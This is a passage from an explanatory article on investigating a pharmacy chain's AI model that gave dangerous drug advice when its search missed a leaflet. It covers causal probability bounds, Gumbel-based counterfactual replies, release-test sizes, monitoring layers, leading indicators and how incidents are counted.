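A simple protection is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it here to 0.25 percent. The leaflet result would pass even if it were one of a thousand tests. Investigators should also list the factors before they start. They should repeat any positive result with fresh samples, because the largest measured effect is probably due in part to luck.

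Small differences take far more runs to detect. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between rates of 1.2 and 0.1 percent at the 5 percent significance threshold, investigators need about 850 runs of each condition. For a difference between 0.2 and 0.1 percent, they need about 23,500 runs of each, and the stricter threshold used when testing 20 factors nearly doubles that. With so many runs needed, it makes sense to begin with factors that somebody in the control structure could change.

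Some factors matter only in combination. An instruction to keep answers short might do no harm when the assistant has the leaflet, but might lead it to omit a warning when it has to rely on what it learned in training. An investigator who tested the instruction only with the leaflet would wrongly conclude that it was harmless. Testing for a combined effect takes four conditions: neither factor, each alone, and both.

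### What raised the rate and what caused this answer

The contrast test shows that a missing leaflet raises the rate of dangerous answers. It can't show that a missing leaflet caused this customer's answer, because nobody knows whether the search missed it that day. Before looking at the answer, the investigators put that probability at 10 percent. But a dangerous answer is 12 times as likely without the leaflet, so the answer is evidence of a miss:

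$$P(\text{missed}\mid\text{hazardous})=\frac{0.1\times 0.012}{0.1\times 0.012+0.9\times 0.001}=\frac{0.0012}{0.0021}\approx 0.57$$

This 57 percent is rough. It would fall to 39 percent if the search misses 5 percent of such questions, and rise to 75 percent if the search misses 20 percent. The two propensities are also uncertain, and the figure would range from 20 percent with both at the least favorable ends of their intervals to 87 percent with both at the most favorable ends.

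Even if the search did miss the leaflet, the assistant might have given the same advice with it. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the *probability of necessity* as the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without a factor, given that both the factor and the outcome did occur. If $p_1$ is the rate with the factor and $p_0$ the rate without it, then

$$PN \ge 1-\frac{p_0}{p_1}$$

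Here the factor is the miss, so the bound is 1 − 0.001/0.012, or about 92 percent. This follows from treating each run as using one set of random numbers. Of 1,000 typical sets, 12 lead to a dangerous answer without the leaflet and 1 does with it. That one may be among the 12, so the leaflet would have prevented at least 11 of the 12 dangerous answers.

The bound assumes *exogeneity*, or no confounding, which means that whatever determines whether the factor is present must not affect the outcome in some other way. The reruns meet this condition because the investigators decided when to include the leaflet, but the chain's logs might not. If the search tends to miss the leaflet when customers misspell a drug's name, and the misspelling also confuses the assistant, a comparison of logged conversations would mix the effect of the missing leaflet with that of the misspelling. Tian and Pearl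 point out that investigators can test for exogeneity by comparing experimental with ordinary data.

The bound becomes the exact value if we also assume *monotonicity*, which here means that a missing leaflet never prevents a dangerous answer. This is plausible but not certain, since the assistant could occasionally misread the leaflet and give bad advice because of it. The investigators should therefore report "at least 92 percent". Sampling error matters more than this assumption, because the bound drops to 56 percent when both rates are at the unfavorable ends of their intervals.

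Tian and Pearl use an invented lawsuit to show how the simple ratio can mislead. In an experiment, 16 in 1,000 patients who took a drug died, compared with 14 in 1,000 who did not, so the ratio gives a probability of only 12.5 percent that the drug was necessary for a user's death. In ordinary use, 2 of 1,000 people who chose the drug died, and so did 28 of 1,000 who avoided it. According to the experiment, 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if nobody had taken the drug. The deaths among those who avoided it account for all 28, so the two users who died would have lived without it, and the probability that the drug was necessary for their deaths is 100 percent. Terminally ill patients had avoided the drug, which hid its effect in ordinary use.

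An experiment on random pharmacy questions could similarly understate the effect of a miss if real misses are concentrated in questions where the leaflet matters most. The investigators partly avoid this problem by rerunning the injured customer's own conversation. More detailed data can also help. Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, narrows the bounds using additional measured characteristics, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) does so using partial knowledge of what affects what.

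By combining their two results, the investigators can estimate the probability that the search missed the leaflet and that the leaflet would have prevented the answer. It is between 52 percent (0.57 × 0.92) and 57 percent. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often treated a doubling of risk as enough for legal responsibility, since the probability of necessity is then above one half. A miss multiplies the risk by 12, which meets that standard, but a court that applied it would be assuming that the miss happened.

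A miss is also rarely sufficient to cause a dangerous answer. Among customers who had the leaflet and got a safe answer, removing the leaflet would have made the answer dangerous for only about 1.1 to 1.2 percent. Tian and Pearl recommend that an explanation cover both necessity, which concerns the particular event, and sufficiency, which concerns the general tendency. If the leaflet was missing in this customer's case, having it would probably have protected them, but most customers without it come to no harm.

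The chain can act without determining what happened to this customer. If it repairs the search so that it always returns the leaflet, the expected number of dangerous answers on the old snapshot falls by 52 percent, from 105 a month to 50 (50,000 × 0.001). No improvement to the search can prevent the remaining 50.

### Replaying the same random numbers

The customer may still want to know what the assistant would have said with the leaflet. A *same-noise counterfactual* addresses this question by changing the context but keeping the random numbers from the original reply. Resampling doesn't, because each new run uses new random numbers. Two groups of researchers developed same-noise counterfactuals for language models in 2024, using a sampling method called the Gumbel-max trick.

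The software draws a separate random number $u_i$ for every token from a fixed curve called the Gumbel distribution, adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability, and picks the highest total:

$$\text{next token}=\arg\max_i\,(\log p_i+u_i)$$

This gives each token exactly its usual probability of being chosen. To examine what a closure notice would have changed in the bridge example, the investigator adds the notice, recalculates the probabilities and reuses the same $u_i$. Suppose the notice raises the probability of "closed" from 0.70 to 0.985 and lowers that of "open" from 0.20 to 0.005 and that of "icy" from 0.10 to 0.01.

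| Token | Random number | Total without the notice | Total with the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| "closed" | 0.10 | −0.36 + 0.10 = −0.26 | −0.02 + 0.10 = 0.08 |
| "open" | 1.90 | −1.61 + 1.90 = 0.29 | −5.30 + 1.90 = −3.40 |
| "icy" | 0.50 | −2.30 + 0.50 = −1.80 | −4.61 + 0.50 = −4.11 |

Adding the notice changes the answer with the highest total from "open" to "closed", so the notice would have prevented the dangerous answer for this driver with these random numbers.

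In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) save the state of the random number generator at each token so they can regenerate the random numbers later. Saving only the seed isn't enough if the software restarts partway through a reply, because the numbers would then be used for different tokens.

If nobody saved the random numbers used to sample the reply, *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) gives a method for drawing new ones that are consistent with it. For each token in the reply, the software draws a winning total, draws lower totals for all the other tokens, and subtracts the model's scores to get the random numbers. Many sets of numbers could have produced the same reply, so the investigator repeats this to get a range of alternative replies.

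Chatzi and colleagues tested their method on two small open models. In one example, they changed a fictional captain's name from Lyra to Maeve partway through a story. The continuation matched the original word for word at first, then gradually diverged and ended differently. Across 4,000 altered replies, continuations generated with the original random numbers stayed closer to the original text than those generated with new ones.

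Both groups acknowledge a more basic limit, which is that the method's result depends on how the software turns random numbers into tokens. Suppose the travel assistant's software instead draws one number between 0 and 1 and lists the tokens in the order "closed", "open", "icy". If a driver was told "open", the number drawn was between 0.70 and 0.90. With the notice, every number below 0.985 gives "closed", so the notice would have prevented every "open" answer. If the software lists "open" first, the number drawn for a driver who was told "open" was below 0.20. With the notice, numbers below 0.005 still give "open", so 2.5 percent of these drivers would have got the same answer.

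Both versions give each token the same probability in both contexts, so an investigator can't distinguish them by resampling. Tian and Pearl's bounds for "open" are 97.5 and 100 percent, a range that includes the values from both versions. An investigator who doesn't know the sampler can still report the bounds, but reporting a single counterfactual reply would imply knowledge they don't have.

Researchers often choose the Gumbel method because it keeps the original token unless another token has become relatively more probable. Chatzi and colleagues report that Haugh and Singal criticize this property, arguing that it suits only some applications and can allow counterfactuals it was supposed to rule out.

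In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) object that matching tokens can miss the meaning. In their example, a game-playing agent sees a bear and picks option 2, to hide. In another scene, with a lion, option 2 is to face the animal. Reusing the noise from the first scene makes the agent more likely to pick option 2 again, even though its first choice was cautious.

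An alternative to the token method sorts actions by meaning, such as cautious or bold, and carries that category over to the new scene. In a test with short biographies written by an older model, GPT-2 XL, the most likely profession changed in 4 percent of cases with this method and in 40 percent with the token method. Sorting by meaning needs no access to the model's internals, but it takes many samples, and the result depends on how the investigator defines the groups.

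The pharmacy investigators can't use the token methods because they have no saved random numbers and the developer has given them only ordinary access. The bounds from the reruns are the best they can do. The developer could do better next time by saving the generator's state.

### Questions for the people above the assistant

A missing leaflet explains much of the rate, but not why the search repeatedly failed to retrieve it or why the assistant answered without it. A CAST investigator has to take those questions to the people and companies higher in the control structure.

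The chain's logs already showed that the search missed the leaflet for one question in ten. Investigators can ask who could have seen this and what they made of it. Leveson asks similar questions about the Moerdijk explosion, where a change in the catalyst had already led to incidents at other Shell sites. She asks whether the company's safety information system included those incidents, and whether the plant's designers looked for them there or saw them and thought they didn't apply. In the chain's case, an engineer may have seen the misses as a matter of search quality and never told the pharmacists, who would have recognized the danger.

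**Were the tests before release large enough, and did they include the conditions that matter?** The earlier calculation showed that a test of 300 random questions would probably have found no dangerous answers. A larger test could also mislead if the testers pasted the correct leaflet into every question, because they would measure only the lower propensity of 0.1 percent and might by chance see no dangerous answers. The developer probably tested the model without this chain's search software, so perhaps neither company tested what happens when the search fails.

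**Who could withdraw the assistant, and would they have known when to?** At Moerdijk, managers seemed to rely on operators to notice anything strange and stop the process, but did not give them the information or training to do it. Operators who lacked the necessary experience wrote the reactor's restart instructions, and no safety expert reviewed them. A pharmacy chain that expects customers to check the assistant's advice with a pharmacist relies on people who have even less information than the operators had.

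The investigators should ask who would have received a report of a high rate and what that person had to do about it, because a known problem can go unfixed if nobody has to respond. *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) describes an audit at Bhopal, two years before the disaster, that found many of the safety devices inoperable or inadequate. Union Carbide did not make sure that anyone fixed them. An MIT report on clinical software at the US Department of Veterans Affairs makes related recommendations, including new oversight roles and better coordination with vendors.

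### Showing that a fix works

Suppose the chain sets an interim target of fewer than 10 dangerous answers a month, or 0.02 percent of 50,000 questions. By the rule of three, it needs 15,000 runs without a dangerous answer to show this at 95 percent confidence. If the judge catches only 95 percent of dangerous answers, the chain needs about 15,800 runs. The runs should use a random sample of real questions, since the target applies to all customers.

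Repairing the search alone would almost certainly fail this test, because it leaves a rate of about 0.1 percent, or about 15 dangerous answers in 15,000 runs. The chain also needs a safeguard that works when the leaflet is present, such as a check on answers before customers see them.

A good fix can fail the test too. If the true rate is 0.01 percent, half the target, 15,000 runs come out clean only 22 percent of the time. The chain can choose a larger test that tolerates a few dangerous answers:

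| Dangerous answers in the test | Runs needed to show a rate below 0.02% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 15,000 |
| 1 | 23,700 |
| 2 | 31,500 |
| 3 | 38,800 |

The chain should pick a row before it starts. If it begins with 15,000 runs and adds more every time a dangerous answer turns up, it has several chances to pass, and its confidence falls below 95 percent.

A fix may also change behavior it wasn't meant to change. Ravfogel and colleagues used same-noise counterfactuals to check edits to a model's knowledge, including one meant to move the Louvre from Paris to Rome. Of the counterfactual sentences about the Louvre, 54.6 percent placed it in Rome and the rest still placed it in Paris. The edits also altered sentences on unrelated subjects. These were older, small models, but a pharmacy should expect something similar from a new system prompt or a retrained model. It should check that the assistant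 still answers other drug questions correctly and hasn't begun to warn customers against medicines they can safely take together.

The test result applies only to the version tested. The investigators measured a rate of 0.3 percent for the new snapshot without the leaflet, but they haven't tested it with the leaflet, so they can't yet say how many dangerous answers would remain today if the search were repaired. They need that fourth measurement before the chain relies on the repair, and the chain has to repeat the tests after every later version change. Between full tests, it could run a smaller one without the leaflet. Dangerous answers are more common in that condition, so a large change would show up sooner.

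Live monitoring can catch problems that tests miss. Sidhu and colleagues describe several layers of monitoring that AI companies use: fast filters that screen each request and reply, slower models that examine what the filters flag, and periodic reviews of the logs. They warn that people have to sort through the alerts, and that this work grows with the system. A judge that wrongly flags 1 percent of safe replies would give the chain's pharmacists about 500 false alarms a month, or 16 a day.

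The chain also needs a rule for when to suspend the assistant. At the target of 10 dangerous answers a month, it would expect two or three in a typical week. If it suspends the assistant whenever pharmacists confirm seven or more in a week, chance alone would trigger a suspension about once in two years, even at that rate. If the rate returned to 105 a month, or about 24 a week, the rule would almost certainly trigger a suspension in the first week.

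### Watching the assumptions behind the fix

By the time the monitor finds a dangerous answer, a customer may have followed it. A *leading indicator* is a sign of rising risk that people can see before an accident. The process industries have spent decades looking for indicators, such as maintenance backlogs, that work everywhere. Leveson considers the results disappointing, which is one reason she bases her warning signs on the assumptions behind each system.

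According to slides from the Flight Safety Foundation (2018), accidents happen when assumptions are wrong, either from the start or because something changed. The slides list four steps: identify vulnerabilities, identify the existing controls and the assumptions behind them, develop indicators, and plan what to do when an indicator gives a warning. Leveson writes that at Moerdijk, a check for changes in the catalyst could have controlled the risk.

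The pharmacy chain could start with these assumptions:

| Assumption | What to watch | Planned response |
|---|---|---|
| The search finds the right leaflet | The daily share of drug questions for which it finds none | Send those questions to a pharmacist |
| The model is the one the chain tested | The identifier on each reply | Stop and repeat the tests |
| Customers ask the kinds of questions in the test | The share of questions about drugs that the test left out | Extend the test |
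| Pharmacists have time to read flagged answers | The number of answers per pharmacist and the time spent on each | Add staff or limit the assistant's hours |

Such indicators can reveal a change much faster than a count of dangerous answers. The search misses about 167 leaflets a day, and that number usually varies by a dozen or so by chance. If the misses doubled, the chain would know the same day. On the old snapshot, the same doubling would raise dangerous answers only from about 3.5 to 5.3 a day, and it could take weeks to distinguish that rise from chance.

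Leveson warns against using estimated likelihood to decide which indicators to keep. Engineers estimated that the Boeing 787 would have one battery problem in 10 million flight hours, but two occurred in the first 52,000. Even the chain's measured rates apply only to the versions and questions tested, so the chain shouldn't drop an indicator because the last test gave a low rate.

People can also disable an indicator by adjusting it. When the refrigeration unit at Bhopal was shut down, somebody raised the high-temperature alarm threshold to match, and the plant lost its early warning. The chain would lose its early warning in the same way if the search began missing 15 percent of leaflets and an engineer raised the alert level from 12 to 20 percent to stop the messages.

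### One incident or many

If the assistant gave about 105 dangerous answers in the month of the injury, it is unclear whether the chain had one incident or 105. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem. They say nobody has settled when an AI incident begins and ends, whether a recurring failure counts once or many times, or how to count harm from one model across many people and deployments.

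Existing definitions of an incident give different totals. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by harm that has occurred, so the chain knows of one. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, also accepts events that nearly caused harm, which could include many of the other answers. The OECD's definition allows an incident to be a "series of events", so the whole month might count as a single incident.

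Counting every answer separately shows the scale and helps the chain remember that each customer may need a warning. But 105 investigations of the same search software and model would waste effort. The count would also make a heavily used assistant look more dangerous than a less used one with the same rate. Counting only injuries makes the total depend on which customers happened to take the ibuprofen.

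A reasonable compromise is to open one incident for each set of shared conditions and record in it the estimated number of dangerous answers, the number of people known to be harmed, and the number of customers warned. In the pharmacy case, the shared conditions are the old snapshot and the faulty search. The dangerous answers the assistant gave despite having the leaflet belong in the same record for now, because nobody can tell from the chain's logs which ones they were.

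A recurrence after a fix should count as a new incident if a control that the chain relied on has stopped working, because investigators then have to ask why. Wong (2021) attributes repeated harm in healthcare to ineffective reporting systems and unaddressed causes in *Implementing CAST and Designing the STAMP-Enhanced Learning And Reporting System*. If hospitals or pharmacies file each recurrence as an unrelated event, they can easily miss that the previous fix failed.

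The chain should close an incident only when tests show that the rate is below its limit. A month without complaints is weak evidence of that. If customers complain about one in 50 dangerous answers, and the repaired search still leaves 50 such answers a month, the chain would receive no complaints in more than a third of months.
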